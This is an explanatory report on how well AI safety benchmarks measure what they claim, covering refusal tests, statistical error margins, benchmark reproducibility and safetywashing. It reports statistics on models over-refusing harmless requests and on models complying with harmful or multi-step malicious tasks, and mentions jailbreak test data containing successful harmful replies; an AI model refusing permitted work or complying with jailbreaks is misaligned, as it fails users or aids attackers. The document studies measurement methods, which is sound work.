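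A benchmark's name may not show how far its claim goes beyond what it counts. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) groups SORRY-Bench and part of SG-Bench together as refusal tests. SORRY-Bench's developers describe its subject as "safety refusal", which is close to what it counts. SG-Bench's developers describe theirs as the safety of language models in general, so they have to defend more of the steps in the table.

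A high refusal rate also doesn't reliably show that a model withholds dangerous help. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 models between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless requests but complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless requests and complied with 0.3% of the harmful ones. With only 21 models, the true correlation could still be moderate in either direction.

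But no improvement to the 500 requests could establish the last two steps. For those, a team would need to study what people can do with and without the model, or collect evidence of misuse after release. A refusal rate can't replace that evidence, as Yu and colleagues argue in their review of 210 safety benchmarks.

### Can a benchmark be valid for every use?

Some researchers would object to rating a benchmark's validity. In educational testing, the usual view is that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score, so a test can't be valid in general. A driving test may be a good way to decide who can drive alone but a poor way to choose racing drivers.

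The refusal benchmark has the same problem, because a single validity score could not serve a developer, a school and a regulator. A developer could use the benchmark to check whether an update had made a chatbot less likely to refuse openly criminal requests. The 500 requests don't have to represent every kind of attacker for that purpose, as long as the test and the grading stay the same. A school that wanted a chatbot for teenagers would need requests like the ones teenagers send. A regulator concerned about biological weapons would need evidence about persistent, knowledgeable users and about the help they could get elsewhere.

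Chen and colleagues partly accept this objection. They divide their 56 benchmarks into 42 tests of clinical work and 14 tests of medical knowledge, and argue against judging one kind by standards meant for the other. In a separate analysis, they score each kind only on the criteria relevant to it, so a knowledge exam loses no points for failing to simulate a hospital. This is fairer to the exam's developers, but a company can still cite the exam as evidence that its model is ready to treat patients.

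The best reply to the objection is that developers can state the intended use and reviewers can judge the evidence for it. BetterBench already gives points for describing intended uses and explaining how people should and shouldn't interpret the score. Bean and colleagues also want developers to justify a benchmark's relevance to real applications and list the aspects of the phenomenon it leaves out. These requirements make the developers' claim specific enough to test, though they don't establish the benchmark's validity for every purpose.

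Reviewers can tell whether a benchmark measures what it claims only if its stated use is narrow. "Measuring safety" could cover anything from insults to nerve agents, so a reviewer could not decide how much evidence was enough. If the stated use is "detecting whether an update weakens refusals of openly criminal requests in English", a reviewer could check the claim by rerunning the test on two versions of a model. Developers may be reluctant to describe a benchmark this narrowly, since a broad claim attracts more attention.

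Readers may ignore even a careful statement of how a benchmark should be used. HELM Safety, for example, combines the results of five benchmarks into one average. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), people commonly read that average as a measurement of model safety. Even if the developers of each benchmark described an appropriate use for it, someone would still have to argue separately for what the average means.

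## What do reviews of safety benchmarks find?

Two studies from 2026 looked for weaknesses across many safety benchmarks. Yu and colleagues read the papers behind 210 of them. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues tried to run the code that came with 31.

### How Yu and colleagues chose and coded the benchmarks

The team searched conference papers and preprints for titles and abstracts that contained "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias" or "adversarial". It kept papers that introduced a benchmark meant to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI. This definition is broad, so the 210 include well-known jailbreak tests as well as a test of self-driving cars in unfamiliar conditions and one of fairness in software that sharpens photographs.

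The coders worked in batches, found no new patterns after about 160 benchmarks, and coded 50 more to check before stopping. This is a sensible way to identify kinds of problems, but it doesn't produce a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for safety benchmarks in general.

Two authors first tried out the coding scheme on ten benchmarks and discussed their disagreements. One author then coded each benchmark and another checked the result. The paper doesn't report how often the checkers disagreed, and its authors advise readers to treat the counts as trends rather than precise measurements. The published coding table supports that advice, because it lists the benchmark UnQover twice, under two different references, and the entries differ in three of the nine columns. One entry may have the wrong name, or two coders may have read the same benchmark differently.

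### The main results

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges uncertainty | 198 | 94% |
| Uses a fixed set of test material | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only known, specified risks | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly on pass/fail proportions | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single questions and answers | 143 | 68% |
| Bases its definitions or measures on an outside standard | 79 | 38% |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |
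| Grades the severity of harm | 36 | 17% |
| Justifies those grades | 14 | 7% |

The 81% comes from sorting risks by whether researchers are aware of them and whether researchers understand them. It covers 170 benchmarks, which test familiar failures with prepared material, such as a list of published jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new forms of a familiar risk, for example with a program that keeps altering a jailbreak until it works. Five test for a problem that researchers know from other fields but rarely treat as a safety issue. Only two look for failures that nobody had specified. In one of them, several models were put together and copied each other's behaviour.

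A benchmark has to specify something to measure, so the 81% isn't alarming on its own. Car makers also crash-test for the collisions they know about. But a good score is misleading if readers assume it covers harms nobody tested for. The 34% is therefore more worrying, because most of the papers don't clearly state what the benchmark leaves out.

Pass/fail benchmarks don't measure severity, so they count insulting a user and giving a user instructions for a nerve agent as equal failures. Of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity, 14 justify their grades with earlier research, industry standards or company policies. In the other 22, the grades come from the developers' own judgement or a language model's labels, or have no stated justification. Averaging grades also requires a stated scale, since a harm of grade 4 may be much more than twice as bad as one of grade 2.

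Coders could mark a feature as present, partly present or absent, and two of the percentages depend on how the team treated "partly present". The 79% includes dozens of benchmarks with that mark, such as TruthfulQA and RealToxicityPrompts. The 34% leaves out papers that only partly describe their blind spots. Both choices are defensible, but they make the field look worse.

The 68% figure matters most when attackers are determined, because a model can refuse single malicious requests but still accept multi-step tasks, as GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's test.

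### Acknowledging uncertainty without measuring it

The best result in the table, 94%, is the least reassuring because a benchmark could qualify with one sentence in its paper's limitations section. The paper only had to identify a source of variation, such as random differences between a model's replies or disagreement between graders. Yu and colleagues found that most teams did this with a disclaimer. Some also measured agreement between graders, repeated their runs or calculated 95% confidence intervals, but Yu and colleagues don't say how many.

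Other reviews suggest that the missing figure is much lower than 94%. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and Reuel and colleagues found none for more than half of theirs. Those reviews covered different benchmarks, so they can't supply the missing figure, but they are a good reason not to treat the 94% as evidence of statistical care.

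A benchmark can meet a documentation criterion without following the practice the criterion is supposed to encourage. Nearly every safety benchmark passes a checklist item that requires developers to discuss uncertainty, but many fail one that requires a margin of error beside each main score. BetterBench partly accounts for this difference by giving only partial credit for acknowledging a problem.

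*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measures one source of uncertainty well but omits another. It contains 5,694 risky requests in 314 narrow categories taken from government regulations and company policies. GPT-4o grades each reply as harmful help, an ambiguous answer or a refusal. The paper reports high agreement (0.86) between these grades and human ones, but gives no margins of error for the refusal rates.

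This hardly matters for the overall rates. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 89% of the 5,694 requests, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point either way. But Zeng and colleagues also compare refusals in individual categories, such as hate speech about age and hate speech about occupation. The average category has only 18 requests, so a refusal rate of 50% would have a margin of about 23 points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because the 18 requests aren't independent. The team wrote 5 to 10 basic requests per category and reworded them in unusual dialects or with appeals to authority.

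### Weighting failures by how common each request is

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations. Several are meant to improve reporting, for example by stating which risks were left out, the reasons for severity grades, and the exact versions of the model and grader. They also recommend a safety margin like those used in engineering, so that anyone who uses a benchmark to predict failures after release assumes a higher rate than the measured one, to allow for situations nobody tested.

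The most concrete proposal is to weight each failure rate by how often users make that kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all user messages that belong to the category. Yu and colleagues took refusal rates from AIR-Bench and its public leaderboard, and prevalence from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. The table applies the formula to Claude 3 Haiku.

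| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of user messages | Requests not refused, per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |

The refusal rates for sexual content and violence differ by only about four percentage points, but users would encounter failures on sexual content almost ten times as often as failures on violence.

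These inputs come from the paper's appendix, where the results follow from the formula. In the latest version of the paper, two results in a shorter table in the main text don't follow from it. The refusal rates and prevalences in those rows give about 0.0015 and 0.009, but the table lists 0.0115 and 0.0012. The appendix gives 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.0012 for violence, so some figures in the main text are probably in the wrong row, though this doesn't affect the argument.

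Yu and colleagues write that the weighting preserves the ranking of models. That is true within a single category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but not when the categories are added together. Llama 3 8B ranks seventh of 20 models by overall refusal rate, but adding up the four estimated frequencies moves it to third, ahead of Claude 3 Opus. Llama refuses 80.2% of the sexual requests and Opus refuses 68.8%, and these requests are so common that they determine the total.

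A regulator would therefore need to account for severity before using such a total. Given how often each occurs, a self-harm failure would have to be about a thousand times as serious as a sexual-content failure to count equally. In a total based on frequency alone, requests for help with a nerve agent would barely count, however bad the result. Yu and colleagues make this point and want risk estimates to include severity.

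The prevalence figures are also rough. WildChat collected conversations through a free, anonymous chatbot shared on Reddit, and warns that anonymity may have attracted more toxic conversations than usual. One automatic filter flagged 6.05% of user messages and another flagged 8.12%, but both flagged the same message in only 3.73% of cases. Even a million conversations may contain too few of the rarest and worst requests to estimate how common they are.

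The formula also holds only if a model treats real requests the way it treats the benchmark's. Zeng and colleagues wrote their requests to make the risky intention clear, which real users may not do. Their refusal rate excludes ambiguous replies, so the formula counts some replies as failures even though they helped nobody. Yu and colleagues offer the calculation as an illustration, and it does show that equal refusal rates can mean very different numbers of failures.

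### From failure rates to money and people

A second illustration turns a failure rate into an expected legal cost. Yu and colleagues imagine a platform with 1,000 daily users, where a small share of the messages try to get copyrighted material out of the model, GPT-4 Turbo. They multiply five numbers:

- about 3.65 million messages a year
- a 1% share of messages that use a jailbreak
- a 0.6% failure rate on copyright requests, from the benchmark HarmBench
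- a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit
- a typical award of $31,591.

The product is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000.

Only the 0.6% comes from a safety benchmark, and some of the other numbers are weaker. The 1% covers jailbreaks for any purpose, because nobody knows how many concern copyright. About two thirds of the jailbreaks behind that figure come from three prompts whose names suggest erotica, such as "NsfwGPT". The typical award is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, but an expected cost requires the ordinary average, which a few huge awards pull upwards. If awards on that scale follow the bell curve implied by the paper's cut-offs, the average is about $400,000 and the yearly cost is roughly 13 times higher. The authors deliberately chose the typical award and warn that large awards would raise the estimate by orders of magnitude.

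The team also built a small benchmark in which chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. The benchmark used national survey data for how common each problem is and a clinical scale for severity. A language model graded the replies and gave exactly the same mark as an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items.

In scenarios about a suicide attempt that caused injury, the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The gap comes from the number of users, because the team assumed that OpenAI's product had 59% of the teenage audience and Anthropic's had 3%. Per conversation, the severity-weighted shortfall was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol (about 0.34, compared with 0.52). The burden estimate would help a health agency decide which company to talk to first, but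 a school choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation, because it could easily pick the worse model if it relied on the burden estimate.

### A checklist for safety benchmarks

The recommendations also come as a checklist of 37 items, each marked as low, medium or high effort. The first version's abstract mentioned a checklist. A later version's abstract refers to guiding questions instead, but the appendix still contains the full list.

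Yu and colleagues tried their checklist on AIR-Bench, which fully met 7 items, partly met 15 and missed 15. AIR-Bench did well on the items about defining harms and explaining whose rules were used. It missed the items on contamination, interactive testing and confidence intervals, and its BenchRisk score is also low. This is the paper's only assessment, and the checklist's own creators did it, so it's unclear whether other reviewers would give the same marks.

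### How much of the code runs

A paper can describe an evaluation carefully and still come with code that nobody else can run. Chu and colleagues looked for every benchmark paper on jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions planted in a model's input to hijack it) or hallucination (false statements that sound right). They covered the period from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to 1 November 2024 and found 31 papers, 27 of which had a public code repository. For comparison, they collected 382 other papers on the same topics.

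Two doctoral researchers independently followed each repository's instructions on a powerful server. They allowed four hours for setup and debugging, and the team kept the better of the two results. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Result | Papers | Share of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| The example ran without changes | 12 | 39% |
| The example ran after changes | 9 | 29% |
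| The example did not run | 3 | 10% |
| There was no code to run | 7 | 23% |

Of the 24 benchmarks with code that Chu and colleagues reviewed, half ran without modification, nine needed changes and three never ran. The abstract reports that only 39% of repositories run without modification, but that percentage also counts seven papers without code. Chu and colleagues also write that 61% of repositories need modifications before they run, a figure that includes those seven papers and the three benchmarks that never ran.

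Half is still a poor result for software meant to let other people repeat a test. The usual causes of failure were mismatched software library versions and file paths that didn't exist on the new computer. Getting a first successful run took about two hours on average. When the team surveyed 42 researchers in the field, 32 said they usually spend less than two hours deciding whether a repository is usable.

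Only five of the 31 benchmarks had a flawless installation guide, and only two repositories included guidance on ethical use. In the files of JailbreakBench, a popular jailbreak test, the team found 940 replies marked as successful jailbreaks, in plain text and without a warning. These replies could help an attacker, but their presence doesn't make the benchmark's scores less accurate.

Benchmark developers did better than other researchers in some respects. They published a repository for 87% of their papers, compared with 44% for the comparison group. Their code also scored slightly higher on Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style (an average of 5.9 out of 10, versus 5.2).

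Chu and colleagues found no significant change over time in Pylint scores, ease of maintenance or the share of code that ran. Installation guides became more common, but that result depends on a first half-year with only two benchmarks, one of which had no guide. The last period had only three benchmarks, so the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. It also doesn't cover any changes since November 2024.

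### Which benchmarks researchers cite

Nobody keeps a record of which benchmarks researchers use, so Chu and colleagues estimated adoption from citations per day, excluding self-citations. The strongest pattern was a correlation of 0.71 between citations per day and the highest h-index among a paper's authors. The h-index measures how many well-cited papers a person has written. Famous authors may attract attention whatever they publish, or they may produce better benchmarks, and the study can't tell which. But the highest h-index had no significant correlation with code quality.

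Benchmarks with runnable code also had significantly more citations per day than those without accessible code, but the team could not show a difference in citations between benchmarks whose code ran immediately and those whose code needed repairs.

Pylint scores, ease of maintenance and frequency of updates had no significant correlation with adoption. Chu and colleagues conclude that researchers reward code that works but not code that is well written. That is plausible, but the evidence that they don't reward well-written code is weak. With 27 repositories, a single correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be significant at the usual level, and the team's correction for running many tests raises that threshold. The team could therefore have missed a modest correlation between code quality and adoption. In the survey, 20 of the 42 researchers said better code makes them more willing to cite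 a paper, and 14 said it makes no difference.

### Do these flaws lead to wrong answers?

Neither team checked whether the benchmarks it rated poorly produce wrong results about real systems. A low Pylint score may only reflect untidy code, and a pass/fail test of single requests may still rank models correctly.

Chu and colleagues came closest to finding out. Of the 27 repositories, 21 use OpenAI's software library, which changed its commands in version 1.0, and six of the 21 didn't handle the change properly. When the two testers ran into these failures, one rewrote the commands and the other added code to make the old ones work. Both got the benchmarks running. The team warns that such private repairs could make results from different papers impossible to compare, but it didn't report whether the two repairs produced different scores for the same model.

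Testing Yu and colleagues' criticisms would require a different study. Researchers could give the same models single requests and long conversations, grade the replies by severity as well as pass/fail, and check which results best predict misuse after release. The last step is the hardest because most records of misuse belong to the companies whose models are being tested.

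## What can the scores alone show about a benchmark?

Records of misuse are hard to get, but anyone can look up how dozens of models scored on a popular benchmark. Researchers can calculate how much of a single model's score could be luck, and they can compare many models' scores to look for signs that the benchmark is faulty.

### Margins of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set that its developers could have asked. Another sample would give a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much scores typically vary from sample to sample. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is

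SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that gets 400 of 500 questions right scores 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 3.5 points either way, so the interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

Now suppose two models answer the same 500 questions. Model A gets 405 right and model B gets 395, a lead of two points. If we treat the two scores as unrelated, the margin of error on the lead is 5.0 points. But the models had the same result on 450 of the questions, so only the other 50 help to show which is better. A won 30 of those and B won 20. Miller recommends working from these question-by-question differences, which gives

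SE = √((50/500 − 0.02²) / 500) = 0.014

The lead is 2 points with a margin of 2.8, so the interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8. The paired comparison is much more precise, but it still can't rule out that B is the better model. A won 30 of the 50 disagreements, and a fair coin tossed 50 times splits at least that unevenly about one time in five. A would have needed to win 33 for the lead to be statistically significant.

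Miller estimates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a true three-point gap 80% of the time. Under the same assumptions, detecting a two-point gap takes about 2,200.

Leaderboards compare many models at once, which makes it more likely that some leads are due to chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 questions and argues that ranking claims need a correction for the number of comparisons. Six models make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and the comparisons were independent, testing each pair at the 5% level would give a 54% chance of at least one "significant" difference.

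### Related questions and repeated runs

The standard error formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and often they aren't. MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and a model that gets a problem wrong in French will probably get it wrong in German. When Miller treated each problem and its translations as one cluster, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage of text, clustering tripled the standard error.

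Kaur's rough correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in a cluster and ρ, usually between 0 and 1, is how strongly their results are correlated. If 500 questions were 50 questions each worded ten ways, with ρ = 0.1, they would count as about 263 independent ones. The margin of error in the first example would grow from 3.5 to 4.8 points.

Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, a published margin of error of 3.5 points should be between 5.8 and 8.8.

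Running a benchmark several times addresses a different source of random error. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Averaging several answers per question reduces this error, but not the error from which questions the developers happened to choose. Miller gives an example where question difficulty is spread evenly. Collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. A team that counted 500 questions with four answers each as 2,000 independent questions would report too narrow a margin of error.

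Results can also be consistently wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as graders that pick the better of two answers. Two were almost perfectly consistent from run to run but strongly influenced by the order of the answers. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased grader would have chosen the first position half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from 50% by 19 percentage points.

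### What a test with no failures can prove

Suppose a model gives no harmful reply to 300 requests. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which can't be right, so we need to work out which failure rates could plausibly produce this result. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, that is 4.9%. So at 95% confidence, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 1,000 harmful replies to 100,000 similar requests.

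After n requests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes almost 3,000 such requests. A team comparing two models needs about 3,700 requests for each to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 requests.

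A team must also be clear about what it is counting. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive responses, so they would want to know the rate per response.

Few tests repeat a request often enough to find rare failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found no failures in three attempts for 81.7% of its prompt-model pairs. But a prompt that produces a harmful reply one time in ten has a 73% chance of passing all three attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), repeated sampling produced a harmful reply to many more requests.

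The 1% limit applies only to requests like the 300 in the test. If real attackers send other kinds of requests, their success rate could be anything. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. This shows that the prompts don't represent ordinary use, though they could still resemble real attacks. Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks.

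### Scoring a benchmark from many models' results

In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to measure the quality of a benchmark itself, whereas margins of error describe a result. They ran 11 open models from four families on 15 capability benchmarks and calculated three metrics.

**Cross-benchmark ranking consistency** is how well a benchmark's ranking of the models agrees with the rankings from the other benchmarks in its field. Qian and colleagues measure agreement with Kendall's τ:

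τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Each benchmark's Kendall's τ is averaged over the other four benchmarks in the field. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so a τ of 0.75 means that two benchmarks rank about 48 pairs in the same order and 7 in the opposite order.

**The discriminability score** is how far apart the models' scores are:

DS = (σ / s̄) × √d

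where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, s̄ is their mean, and d is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than two percentage points.

**Capability alignment deviation** looks for questions that a larger model gets wrong and a smaller model from the same family gets right. If r is the share of comparisons with such an inversion, then

CAD = e^(−12r)

Despite the name, a higher value is better. No inversions give a CAD of 1, and a rate of 5% gives 0.55. The overall score is

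0.3 × (consistency + 1)/2 + 0.3 × DS + 0.4 × CAD

| Benchmark | Field | Consistency | DS | CAD | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| OmniMath | Mathematics | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| OlympiadBench | Mathematics | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| ARC | Reasoning | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| BBH | Reasoning | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
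| IFEval | Knowledge and understanding | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| DROP | Reasoning | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| EQ-Bench | Knowledge and understanding | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| AMC 22–24 | Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| IFBench | Knowledge and understanding | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| SuperGPQA | Knowledge and understanding | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
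| CommonsenseQA | Reasoning | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and understanding | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| SIQA | Reasoning | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

Qian and colleagues advise developers to aim for a DS above 0.2 and a CAD above 0.6. Only five of the 15 benchmarks exceed both thresholds.

One of the paper's CAD figures for MMLU-Pro must be wrong. The paper reports 0.36 overall but between 0.51 and 0.57 for each of the four model families, and a combined value can't fall outside that range. With a CAD of 0.54, MMLU-Pro would move from second-last to joint sixth.

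### Do these metrics measure quality?

Agreement with other benchmarks is reassuring only if the others are right and measure the same thing. Two benchmarks with the same errors in their answer keys would agree closely. Agreement can also mean that a benchmark is redundant. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single component explained 79.4% of the variation in the scores it studied, so another benchmark that ranks models the same way may add little. Qian and colleagues added two metrics that don't depend on other tests, partly because they recognize that judging benchmarks by other benchmarks is circular. AIME, which they rate best overall, has the lowest consistency of all.

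Rewarding agreement between benchmarks would work particularly badly for safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks and found three distinct abilities. Models that scored high on one of several refusal benchmarks tended to score high on the others but low on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. The consistency metric would give OR-Bench-Hard a lower score because it detects a problem that the refusal benchmarks miss.

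The discriminability score (DS) has two weaknesses. First, it counts a two-point difference as meaningful however few questions there are. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Second, it divides by the mean score, which raises the DS of hard tests. Scores ranged more widely on MATH-500 (49 to 87%) than on SuperGPQA (9 to 40%), but SuperGPQA's DS is twice as high.

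On a safety test, this division would make the DS depend on whether developers report successes or failures. Suppose three models refuse 90%, 95% and 99% of harmful requests. The DS is below 0.1, which Qian and colleagues would call minimal. If the developers report the same results as failure rates of 10%, 5% and 1%, the DS is above 0.6, which counts as good.

Inversions can reveal a wrong answer key, because a strong model may give the right answer while a weak one repeats the key's error. They can also happen by luck. SIQA, a test of social common sense, has three options per question, so a model that guesses will get about a third right. Qian and colleagues blame SIQA's low CAD on its design, but one model scored only 24%, worse than guessing, so the software may have misread some answers. They also describe the runs as free of randomness, but their appendix lists a setting that adds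 some. A test on which every model got every question wrong would have no inversions and therefore a perfect CAD.

For safety tests, an inversion may be the important finding, because some risks grow with capability, such as the risk that a model's knowledge could help someone build a weapon. If a small model is harmless because it knows no chemistry and a larger one from the same family gives a dangerous answer, the question has worked as intended, but CAD would count the question as defective.

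This becomes a practical problem when developers use the metrics to choose questions. Qian and colleagues built shorter tests from about 35% of the questions, favouring those with few inversions and a wide spread of scores. These tests ranked models much as the full ones did (τ = 0.93), but random selection did nearly as well (0.91 ± 0.04). Their rankings were steadier than those from random selection, but they raised the largest Qwen3 model's average from 69.1% to 92.3% and lowered the smallest DeepSeek model's from 28.5% to 15.2%. A safety benchmark shortened this way could lose the questions on which larger models are more dangerous.

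Older statistics from educational testing do not rely on the assumption that bigger models should score higher. One is an item's discrimination, the correlation between getting that item right and doing well on the rest of the test. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote test questions and other models answered them. Models that wrote more invalid questions also tended to write questions with lower discrimination (a correlation of −0.62), which suggests that some tests look hard because their questions are invalid. But the pooled results cover only six question-writing models, and with six data points a correlation must reach about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant.

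### Safetywashing

A benchmark labelled as a safety benchmark could do well on all these statistics and still measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined benchmarks of the time for this problem. The title refers to presenting an advance in capability as an advance in safety.

They first used principal component analysis to combine chat models' results on 12 capability benchmarks into one capabilities score. This method finds the weighted sum of results on which the models differ most, and that sum captured 70.8% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and the results on each safety benchmark, with every safety result arranged so that higher meant safer.

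| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | People would prefer its replies | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | It shows less stereotyping | 0.29 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | It resists them | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
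| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks had a high correlation, so a developer could improve those scores just by training a larger model. The choice of metric also mattered. Brier score and root-mean-square calibration error are both used to measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On the same questions, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score also rewards correct answers, so it mixes calibration with accuracy.

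A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid, because some kinds of safety may really improve with capability. Ren and colleagues argue that in that case, safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve. They also warn that a low correlation is weak evidence of quality. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero.

The team summarized the work in a post on the forum LessWrong, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), where readers raised objections. One, shash42, pointed out that the correlations describe the models companies happened to release. Newer models tend to be more capable and may also have had more safety training, which would produce a correlation even if capability did nothing for safety. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the WMDP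 correlation could reverse. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and don't show a causal link, but defended them as a starting point for finding problems that will persist as models grow.

### What later studies found

Later results support shash42's objection. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The share of safe records that a model labelled correctly correlated with general knowledge at 0.85 across the first nine models, but at 0.16 across 20. There was also an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but the correlation went from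 −0.64 with seven models to 0.02 with 18. A quarter of random draws of seven from those 18 models gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

The study did confirm that the metric matters. R-Judge's official metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. It had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge on the same 20 models. F1 also gives no direct credit for recognizing safe records. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

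F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π = 0.527 that is 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models.

Other studies find that capability is a poor predictor of how safely agents behave. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models misuse dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), coding agents of similar competence had very different safety results. These tests measure different behaviour from ETHICS or TruthfulQA, so they don't contradict the 2024 finding about those benchmarks.

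Weak models can also look safe because they can't finish a harmful task. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, and the safest of the 18 models on it was Llama-3.1-8B, which had one of the lowest scores on graduate-level science. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separated inability from safe choices for eight agents that operate phones. General ability correlated at 0.91 with doing anything relevant at a risky moment, but at only 0.24 with how often those relevant actions were safe. With eight agents, the second figure could be anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.81. Separating the two required a record of what each agent did at the risky moment, which a single safety score doesn't provide.

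## Do the assessments agree with each other?

BetterBench, BenchRisk and similar frameworks score benchmarks, so the same questions apply to them as to the benchmarks themselves. Would a second reviewer give the same score? Would a second framework rank the benchmarks in the same order? Does a high score predict anything that happens later?

### How often BenchRisk's reviewers agreed

McGregor and colleagues tested agreement on one benchmark, BBQ, which is a test of social bias. Five of them separately decided which of BenchRisk's 196 mitigations applied to it. They all agreed on 117, split four to one on 33, and split three to two on the other 46.

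The team summarized this with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects the agreement among several reviewers for chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

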